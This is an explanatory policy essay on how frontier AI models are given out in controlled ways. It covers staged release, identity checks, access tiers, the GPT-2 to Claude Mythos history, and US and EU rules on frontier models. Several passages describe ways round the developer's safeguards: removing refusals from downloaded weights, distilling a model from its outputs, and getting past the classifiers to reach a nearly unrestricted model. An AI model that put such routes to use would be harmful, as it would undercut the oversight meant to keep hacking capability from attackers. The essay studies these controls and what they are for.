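# Controlled distribution of frontier AI models: staged release, identity checks and access rules

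## What controlled distribution means and why it is proposed

Controlled distribution means limiting who gets an AI model, when, and with which capabilities. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The usual reason for it is the risk of misuse, since a model that helps a software company find security flaws in its own product can also help a criminal find them. OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for most of 2019. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, to just over fifty chosen organisations.

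### Hosted access and downloadable weights

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that computes with them. A developer can supply a model in two basic ways. The first is hosted access, in which the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Customers type into a website or connect software to the model through an application programming interface (API), and they receive only the output. The second is to hand over the weights themselves. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

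A developer's control over a model after release depends on whose hardware runs it. Requests to a hosted model go through the developer's machines, so the developer can record them, screen them, limit their number or close the account. A downloaded model runs on the customer's own hardware and sends nothing back to the developer. The customer can retrain it, remove its refusals and give copies to others. If the developer later finds that the model is more dangerous than it had thought, it can take the file off its website and cancel the licence, but existing copies will still work. In a comment to a US government agency on open weights, OpenAI said it had chosen an API for its 2020 model GPT-3 because, with an open-source release, "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

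As a middle course, some developers let only approved researchers download the weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, considers this an unreliable technical barrier because the developer cannot fully monitor whether recipients pass the files on, though it does make sharing harder. Weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

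Withdrawal has limits even for a hosted model. The developer can block further requests, but it cannot take back exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) that the model has already written, or answers that a customer has saved for distillation (training another model on the first one's outputs). If someone steals the weights, the developer can no longer cut off their access to the model.

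### One customer, from application to use

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to successively larger groups, or releases successively stronger versions, with checks between the stages. Tiered access gives different classes of user different capabilities or safeguards at the same time. A developer can combine the two, for instance by opening the least restricted tier months before the others.

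The meaning of "staged release" has also changed. *Staged release*, an undated forum post on what AI companies ought to do, points out that in 2019 the term meant publishing the weights of weaker versions of a model before stronger ones. The term has no precise definition for models offered through an API. It may mean starting with fewer users, a weaker version, or the full model with some functions switched off, such as fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data).

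Suppose a firm of fifteen people tests hospital software for security flaws and wants to use a hosted model that is good at finding them. The procedure it goes through follows *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have. The technical terms follow the digital identity *Glossary* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

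The firm has to wait at first, because the developer has given access only to operating system makers and large security vendors. When the next stage begins, the firm applies, stating what it wants the model for and which employees would use it.

The next step is identity proofing, which establishes, usually once, that an applicant is who they claim to be. NIST divides this into collecting evidence, validating it and verifying it. The firm's director might send in a passport, for example, and the developer would validate that it is genuine and then verify that it belongs to the applicant. NIST's guidelines cover only natural persons, so the firm itself needs separate checks. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests confirming its legal status, assessing its security practices and running background checks on the named staff. Such checks are part of what banks call "know your customer" (KYC), the duty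 to identify customers and assess the risk they pose.

Once the developer knows who a user is, it has to decide what to let them do, which is called authorisation. The report's sample scheme has three tiers. The top tier gives major software suppliers the full model with minimal safeguards. The middle tier is for smaller security companies and researchers. At this level, the model will write a proof-of-concept exploit to show that a flaw is real, but will not plan a detailed attack on a particular target. The hospital testers would be in this tier. Everyone else gets baseline access, with safeguards against cyber capabilities that attackers could also use.

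Each morning an analyst at the firm signs in with a password and a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that cannot be copied off it. This step is authentication, which in NIST's terms means proving possession and control of the authenticators bound to the account. The analyst's passport is not checked again, so the developer learns only that whoever is signing in holds a key tied to an approved person.

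Authorisation then continues as an automatic check on whether the firm's tier covers what the analyst asks for. The tier covers code that demonstrates a flaw in an infusion pump's software, but not a plan for attacking a named hospital, which the model refuses to provide. The developer may also make the approval expire, or require the firm to justify its access again after a time.

These steps should be distinguished because each can fail while the others work. An impostor with a forged passport can get through proofing, and every later sign-in will be technically valid. A stranger with a stolen password and key can sign in as a customer who passed every check. A customer who gave their real identity and signed in correctly can still do damage if the developer has put them in a tier with too much access.

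### The security argument and what it assumes

The case for controlled distribution starts from the overlap between offensive and defensive uses of AI. *Asymmetry by Design* compares offensive and defensive cyber capabilities and finds that they often have similar value to attackers and defenders. Automated penetration testing, in which software probes a network for ways in, shows a defender what to repair and an attacker where to enter. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the programme that gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, makes the same point about finding and fixing flaws. If a vendor and a thief send the same request, a filter that checks only the wording must either block the vendor or help the thief, so proposals for controlled distribution also consider who is asking.

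This assumes that the developer can tell defenders from attackers with reasonable accuracy and that the model offers attackers something they cannot already get. Where open-weight models are just as capable, *Asymmetry by Design* instead suggests that developers promote wide use among defenders. Overlap also does not justify withholding a model from everyone. The report warns of an "offensive overhang", a period in which hostile states or thieves have a capability that defenders have never been allowed to practise with.

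Proponents also argue that the makers of important software should get the model before anyone else, so that they have time to find flaws, write and test repairs, and send them out for administrators to install. An attacker who gets an equally good model six months later will then find fewer unrepaired flaws. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who had earlier helped write *Asymmetry by Design*, compare this to what other researchers call an adaptation buffer: the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its general availability, which society can use to prepare.

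That buffer helps only if rivals lag behind and the organisations given early access repair their systems in time. Ee and Kraprayoon put the past lag of open-weight models at about eight months, and note that a hostile state could build its own model or copy one through distillation. They worry most about whether the repairs will be done. AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws more than the writing of patches, and a patch needs careful testing because a bad one can bring down the systems it was meant to protect. Hospitals and water utilities may lack the staff to use a new tool at all. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, has since tested the head start against public records of software flaws.

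Controlled distribution is also proposed as a way to oversee the users who are admitted. Solaiman observes that a developer offering cloud access can track users, watch for risky behaviour, and revoke access that it has granted selectively. If the developer has also checked who holds each account, it can trace a suspicious request to a person or company, ask for an explanation, or go to the police. Identity checks presumably also deter misuse, because people who know their requests can be traced to them have a reason to behave.

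How strongly identity checks deter misuse depends on several conditions. The name must be real, and the person using the account must be the one the developer approved, which is harder to ensure when people share credentials. Someone must also notice the misuse, and the consequences must matter to the user. Losing an account, and perhaps a reputation, matters a lot to the hospital testers but much less to an intelligence service that can apply again under another name.

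The last reason for restricting access is that developers do not know everything their models will do, or what people will do with them. After two years of selling access to its models, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. If a developer starts with a small group, it can follow use closely and ask people what went wrong, and an error might reach fifty organisations instead of millions of people. The post *Staged release* argues that a narrow first stage adds little if a company tests well before release and monitors well afterwards, but is worthwhile if the company does these things badly or if a small advance in capability could make catastrophic misuse possible.

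Staged release assumes that the first users resemble later ones enough to run into the same faults. This is probably true for ordinary bugs but doubtful for safeguards. Trusted partners have little reason to try to trick the model into helping with a crime, so a first stage with few problems is weak evidence that the safeguards will withstand hostile users. Anthropic's April 2026 plan addressed this by using two models. Vetted organisations would use the powerful one, while Anthropic would test new safeguards on an upcoming, less dangerous model in its Opus line.

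### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce convincing false news. It trained the model in four sizes and released them from smallest to largest. The version with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) came out in February 2019, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI spaced out the releases to leave time to study risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

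OpenAI gave some of that work to outside researchers. By August it had four partners, who were studying how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, how terrorists and extremists might use the model, what biases it has, and how well software can detect its output, according to the company's six-month review. OpenAI reported findings in its November announcement. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low a rate to rely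 on alone. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

That last finding is hard to interpret. The delay may have prevented harm, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to cause much. The delay did not stop others from building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced a replica and said he would publish it in open defiance. Still, OpenAI reported that month that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size, and that teams at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted similar staged releases. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the gradual approach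 but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

Each stage of GPT-2's release made model weights public, so OpenAI could delay the next stage but not reverse earlier ones. For GPT-3, it offered access through an API instead. When the API launched in June 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would pay for research, few customers could have run models that large, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. The commercial reason, which OpenAI listed first, has complicated the debate ever since, because controlling access lets a developer charge all its users as well as cut off those who misuse the model.

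Shevlane (2022) turned the practice into a general proposal called "structured access". Until then, discussion among AI researchers had centred on which code and models to share and which to withhold. Shevlane argued that controlling the flow of information had limits, and that developers should also treat AI software as a tool that people use at arm's length. A developer could then allow some uses and prevent others, without having to choose permanently between keeping a model secret and letting the public download it. Seger and colleagues later examined the open-sourcing of highly capable models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), they advised against unrestricted release of the most capable systems and proposed staged release and gated access, which would keep many of the benefits of openness.

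In practice, companies adopted API access more readily than delayed release. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 shows that large companies closed off their more powerful language models after GPT-2, while smaller groups founded on openness kept publishing theirs. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the leading developers came to test a model, add safeguards and then release it. Meta did the same with downloadable weights. Developers largely stopped holding back finished models for months, as OpenAI had done in 2019.

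Anthropic revived this approach on 7 April 2026, when it announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and a 27-year-old one in the security-focused system OpenBSD. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven outside organisations as launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 largely because of what it predicted people might do with it, whereas Anthropic could point to flaws that maintainers had already confirmed and patched. Anthropic also kept the weights on servers, so it could still change the terms of access. It did so on 6 October 2026, when it opened a programme with three access tiers to qualifying security professionals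 and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

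## What the drafts and rules require, and of whom

Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview and decided who received it, though no US federal statute required either step. The main federal text on releasing frontier models is an executive order that instructs government agencies and makes participation voluntary for developers. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none had reached a floor vote by late September 2026, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). California and the European Union have binding laws on frontier models, which mainly require developers to assess severe risks and document what they do about them.

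Most of the drafts and rules contain little about whether a developer must release a model in stages, check who its customers are or authenticate them when they sign in, or about the penalty for not doing so. This is presumably because their drafters were thinking about how a developer manages risk inside the company. The clauses that do affect distribution were mostly written for another purpose.

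### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The benchmark sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA makes the designation after consulting other officials. Cyber capability is the only criterion, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

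Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot check its own test results against the threshold. The law firm Latham & Watkins says developers of models with significant cyber capabilities should expect to have to ask the government whether their models meet it. The order allows them to ask while a model is still in development.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum. This period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gave its partners two months alone with a model, the government could have it up to three months before general release. Short accounts of the order tend to leave out the trusted partners. The Next Web, for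 instance, describes companies submitting models 30 days before release.

The framework also lets developers work with the government to select the trusted partners, in order to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. As Latham & Watkins point out, the order does not define a trusted partner. It sets no number or criteria, and it leaves open who decides if the developer and the government disagree. The intended beneficiaries may be those listed in Section 2, which directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

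The order describes a staged release in which the government gets access first, chosen partners second and everyone else later, but developers "are not required to" take part (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The last clause of section 3 adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials keep their powers under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export-control law to require licences for two families of Anthropic models.

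The order contains nothing on how a developer should check its customers' identity or authenticate them. Its conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk protect the developer's model while the government has access to it. A developer that stays out faces no penalty. Section 4 instead directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud.

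The framework may well fill some of these gaps, but outsiders cannot tell. On 4 August 2026, several large technology companies went to Washington to review a draft. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it prevents a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments.

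An earlier draft of the order would have given the government longer to review models. Trump called off a planned signing ceremony on 21 May, worried that the text "could dull America's edge on AI technology", and the draft never had legal force. Reports agree that it set a review period of 90 days, but they disagree about whether developers could refuse. The Next Web calls the review mandatory and adds that the government would have gained formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes a voluntary review whose length fell from 90 days to 30. Depending on which report is right, the administration either shortened a voluntary review or gave up the power to require one.

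### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much broader House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. It covers topics from liquid cooling to school curricula. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, the provisions on frontier models are the most important ones for many developers.

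In July the two representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), a bill on that one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Unlike the June draft, the bill is formally before the House, but it is not law.

Both texts define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. The line is 10²⁶ operations, that is, a one followed by 26 zeros of elementary arithmetic steps, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. They differ on which firms they cover:

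- In the June draft, a frontier developer is a firm that has trained such a model, or begun to, and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Above $500 million it becomes a "large" frontier developer.
- In the FRONTIER Act, anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It becomes "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

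The July version therefore covers a firm that spends heavily and sells little, as many AI start-ups do. It also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This could matter a good deal for controlled distribution, because if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall below the threshold and the department would need a new act of Congress to cover them.

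The two versions also differ on hacking. Both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. In the June draft, a model's help in making a weapon counts only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act also counts help with a "cyber weapon". The June definition would mostly not have covered the worry about Mythos Preview, which was that people would use the exploits it wrote.

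#### Staging under the FRONTIER Act

The bill does not require a staged release, though several of its definitions would affect how a developer ran one. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model before or when deploying it. The report would have to cover the model's intended use, its risk assessments and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions", so a developer with access tiers would probably have to describe the general terms of those tiers.

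Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment under the bill, so a developer could give a testing firm access without publishing anything. Giving a bank access so that it can scan its own software does count. But if the developer deploys the model under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, it can send the report to the Commerce Department and wait to publish until the first deployment without such obligations. This is the closest the bill comes to accommodating a trusted-partner stage. The delay removes a possible obstacle to such a stage, since a public report could reveal a capability to attackers before defenders had used it.

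A later release stage could trigger a new report. Under the bill, a "substantial modification" includes any significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new risk assessment necessary, such as allowing fine-tuning, adding a feature or releasing the weights. Expanding access from fifty organisations to the general public looks like such a change, but the text does not make this clear. The department would have 180 days after enactment to write the criteria.

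#### Identity, authentication and company promises

The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to identify their owners, but not their customers. Each developer would have to register with the Commerce Department every year and name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company if it is privately held, or 50% or more if it is publicly traded.

There is also no rule on customer authentication. Large developers would have to explain how they protect unpublished weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, and report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours. Signing in to a hosted model with a stolen password does not expose the weights, so it would presumably not be a reportable incident by itself, even if the account belonged to a trusted partner.

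The bill could still give legal force to checks that a developer adopts voluntarily. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how it handles catastrophic risks, and an outside auditor must check its compliance each year. If a company promised in its framework to verify every customer in the most permissive access tier and then skipped the checks, it would be in breach of the bill, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation and each day counted separately. The company could avoid this by making no such promise, or by changing the framework and publishing a justification within 30 days. Enforceable promises are better than unenforceable ones, but I expect this kind of rule to make lawyers write vaguer frameworks.

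Very large developers would face a harder test, because an independent, government-licensed verification organisation would judge whether their safeguards were adequate as well as whether they followed their own rules. It would report at least every six months. The verifier could recommend stronger customer checks for a dangerous model, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, but the bill does not oblige the developer to accept each recommendation. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

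#### Emergency orders

The Secretary could then impose controlled distribution directly under Section 8, which would allow an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply to particular people, categories of people, uses or channels of access, and could depend on whether specified safeguards or security measures are present. For example, an order might let infrastructure operators keep using a model while suspending everyone else's access, or suspend all outside access until the developer required hardware security keys.

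The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order could last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. Courts could not intervene until the order was final, except on constitutional claims. Breaking an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach could bring a fine of up to $1 million, ten years in prison, or both.

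Orders would also cover modified copies of the restricted model and, unless the Secretary provided otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The provision on later models is aimed at distillation. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not apply to a foreign laboratory that had collected the outputs on its own.

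Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by using section 8. This looks like a response to improvised restrictions such as the June export licences. It is unclear how many such restrictions the rule would prevent, because an official could cite a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

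### Compulsory review in other bills

The FRONTIER Act lets developers decide whether to release a model, except in an emergency. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, takes a different approach. Gottheimer introduced it on 18 September 2026. According to Mills, it would require developers to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release, so that the agency could evaluate whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

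This would make the government stage, which is voluntary under the executive order, compulsory and extend it beyond hacking. Mills does not mention a compute or revenue threshold, a time limit for the review, a penalty, or any duty to release to trusted partners first or to check customers. Mills mentions only a right of access for the NSA, not whether it could stop a release after a bad evaluation, which matters a great deal. Without a veto, the agency could warn the developer or call on whatever other powers the government has.

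Senators were negotiating rules closer to a veto that month. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, describes a proposed duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators also wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under a duty of care, a regulator could argue that selling a dangerous capability to anonymous customers was unreasonable, even if the statute didn't specifically address identity checks. That would be flexible, but developers would learn what counted as reasonable only from guidance or disputes.

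Six AI firms made another voluntary commitment at the end of September, when they and Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All three concern how a company governs itself, and only indirectly which customers it serves.

### State and European rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the federal bills. Developers must publish information about their models and report safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a risk framework. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to stage releases, or to identify or authenticate customers. Like the FRONTIER Act, it mostly requires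 developers to explain the precautions they have chosen.

Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026, and its disclosure requirements begin on 1 January 2027. California may go further, as Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order in September that advances independent oversight and tells officials to explore an AI "kill switch". In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

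The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Customer identity checks and staged release are not on that list, so a state might still be able to require them. A developer would probably challenge such a law, because the bill's exception for state rules on the use of AI does not cover obligations on developers about releasing a model.

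The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists staged access among the measures a developer can use to reduce risk. Its examples are limiting API access to vetted users, widening access gradually as monitoring results come in, and not offering the weights for download at first. A developer that signs the code does not have to use any of these if other measures make the risk acceptable. The chapter gives no method for vetting users. Its security measures include multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, but this protects the developer's own networks.

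Signing the code is voluntary and is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The maximum fine for providers of such models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Authentication and staged release in one text

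No published draft found so far would require both robust customer authentication and staged release. This finding is weak because dozens of AI bills are before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and a short clause in one of them would be easy to miss.

Some texts come fairly close to requiring both staged release and identity checks. The European code makes staged access for vetted users optional, and its authentication measures protect the developer. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could require both, but only for a particular model. The Commerce Department has separately proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but the proposal covers rented computing power and does not require staged release.

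*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would leave more room for such a rule. It follows the way American authorities classify nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, where officials define hazard levels and require safeguards for each. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would set levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies. Hardware keys and a trusted-partner stage would be natural safeguards for a high level, much as a dangerous pathogen needs a locked laboratory and trained staff, but the agencies would decide whether to require them.

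### One developer under each text

Larkfield, a hypothetical company, has trained a hosted model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and found it very good at discovering software flaws. Its revenue was $400 million last year. Over the past 36 months, it had $700 million in revenue and spent $2.5 billion on AI development. Larkfield wants outside testers to evaluate the model for a month. Forty infrastructure companies would then use it confidentially for two months before Larkfield opened it to the public.

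Larkfield would have to ask the government whether Executive Order 14409 covers the model, because none of those figures determines that. If the NSA designated the model, Larkfield could offer the government up to 30 days of access before the forty companies got it, perhaps during the month of outside testing. It could also discuss with officials whether those forty were the right ones. The order would impose no penalty if Larkfield declined to do either.

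Under the June discussion draft, Larkfield would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because its annual revenue is below $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be large, because it passes both the $50 million revenue test and the $1 billion spending test, and it would have to publish a framework, be audited yearly and register. It is well short of "very large", so no licensed verifier would assess whether its safeguards were good enough.

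The FRONTIER Act would let Larkfield keep its plan. The testers' month does not count as a deployment. Larkfield would send its report to the Commerce Department when the forty companies began to use the model, and publish the report when it opened the model to everyone. If it later allowed fine-tuning or released the weights, and the change required a new risk assessment, it would have to produce another report. The Act would not require Larkfield to check passports, inspect company registrations or ask for security keys at any stage.

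SB 53 applies to Larkfield now because its model is above 10²⁶ operations. With revenue of $400 million, the company must publish a report on the model but not a risk framework. If it offers the model in Europe, it must also assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not it signs the code, because the model is thirty times over the EU's threshold. The American AI Security Act would add an NSA evaluation if Larkfield's model counted as one of the most powerful, which is hard to predict without a threshold.

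Now suppose Larkfield trains a smaller model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations that is just as good at finding flaws. SB 53 and both House texts no longer apply to it, although an attacker would find it equally useful. The EU's presumption still applies, and the executive order might too, because its benchmark measures what a model can do. A capability threshold seems better for controlled distribution, since capability is the reason for restricting access. But Larkfield cannot know in advance where the American capability threshold lies, so it cannot plan its stages around it. A compute threshold is cruder, but a company can apply it before training starts.

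The table compares the texts as they stood in autumn 2026. "None reported" means press accounts of a bill mention no such provision.

| Text | Status | Models and firms covered | Staging | Customer identity and authentication | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force; voluntary for developers | Models above a classified cyber benchmark; no firm-size test | Up to 30 days of government access, then jointly chosen partners | No provision | None for developers |
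| May 2026 draft order | Abandoned | Frontier models | 90-day review; reports differ on whether it was compulsory | None reported | None reported |
| Great American AI Act, frontier part | Discussion draft, June 2026; reworked as the FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ operations and $50m annual revenue; "large" above $500m | See FRONTIER Act | See FRONTIER Act | See FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations; extra duties by 36-month revenue and spending | No duty; public report can wait during confidential deployment; emergency orders can limit access | No customer rule; emergency orders can require security measures | Up to $1m per violation per day; up to $10m for breaking an emergency order, or prison if wilful |
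| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House, September 2026 | "Most powerful" models; no threshold reported | Compulsory NSA access before release | None reported | None reported |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation, September 2026 | AI developers; no threshold reported | Government could block unsafe models | None reported | None reported |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations; framework duty above $500m annual revenue | No duty | No provision | Up to $1m per violation |
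| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | In force; voluntary, supporting the binding AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Listed as an optional measure | Vetted users as an example; authentication for the developer's own networks | None in the code; under the AI Act, up to €15m or 3% of turnover |

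## Planning the stages of a release

The rules in force leave the design of a staged release almost entirely to the developer, which must decide what to hold back, who gets access first, how long each stage lasts, and which findings allow or block the next stage. These choices affect one another. For instance, a developer that holds back only a model's hacking capabilities can give the public access much sooner than one that holds back the whole model.

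### What to hold back

A developer can withhold the whole model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This works even if the developer has no reliable filter against misuse. However, if a model is withheld because it could be used to attack web browsers, people who want it for accounting or drug research can't use it either.

Another option is to release the model but hold back some of its capabilities. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers check the requests, and when they detect one about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On the same day it gave Project Glasswing's members Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber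 safeguards lifted.

The members therefore had the same model with reduced safeguards. This lets the developer widen or narrow someone's access just by changing the classifiers, but it also means that anyone who gets past the classifiers on Fable 5 has something close to Mythos 5.

A third approach is to give users the results of a capability without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer the model directly. From that date, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they could not ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products on similar terms. A hospital without the staff to run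 a powerful model could benefit from one in this way.

Some releases are staged because of limited computing capacity rather than security. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June, and planned to charge separately after that, because it was unsure whether it had enough capacity. Developers may announce a "gradual rollout" whether they are short of chips or worried about misuse, so it helps if they give the reason.

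### Who comes first

If the aim is to repair software before attackers can exploit it, the developer should start with the organisations whose repairs protect the most people. Project Glasswing roughly followed this rule. Anthropic chose the first fifty or so organisations itself. When Anthropic announced the project on 7 April, many of its partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme.

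Members were to use the model on their own systems and on open-source code, for tasks such as finding flaws and penetration testing. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Anthropic expected members to share what they learned as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

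On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, including power, water and healthcare. One criterion for admission was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

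Anthropic did not name the new members. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. After the April launch, the law firm CMS had written in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the EU seemed to have had little part in discussions about the model.

The 100-million figure favours large suppliers, which makes sense for a first stage because one patch from an operating system maker can protect every customer who installs it. But a regional hospital would never qualify, and an attack on its old machines may do the most harm. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber capabilities, about a thousand times as many as it had given access to.

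OpenAI instead limited the first users of GPT-5.6 to invited organisations that had an OpenAI account representative, with no waiting list, according to its help page *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. Membership of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's existing programme for verified security users, did not make a user eligible. OpenAI could therefore leave out security researchers it had already vetted, even though it limited the release because of the model's hacking ability. Testing with a group chosen this way can show whether the model works well for large customers, but most defenders get no head start.

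### Fixed periods and conditions

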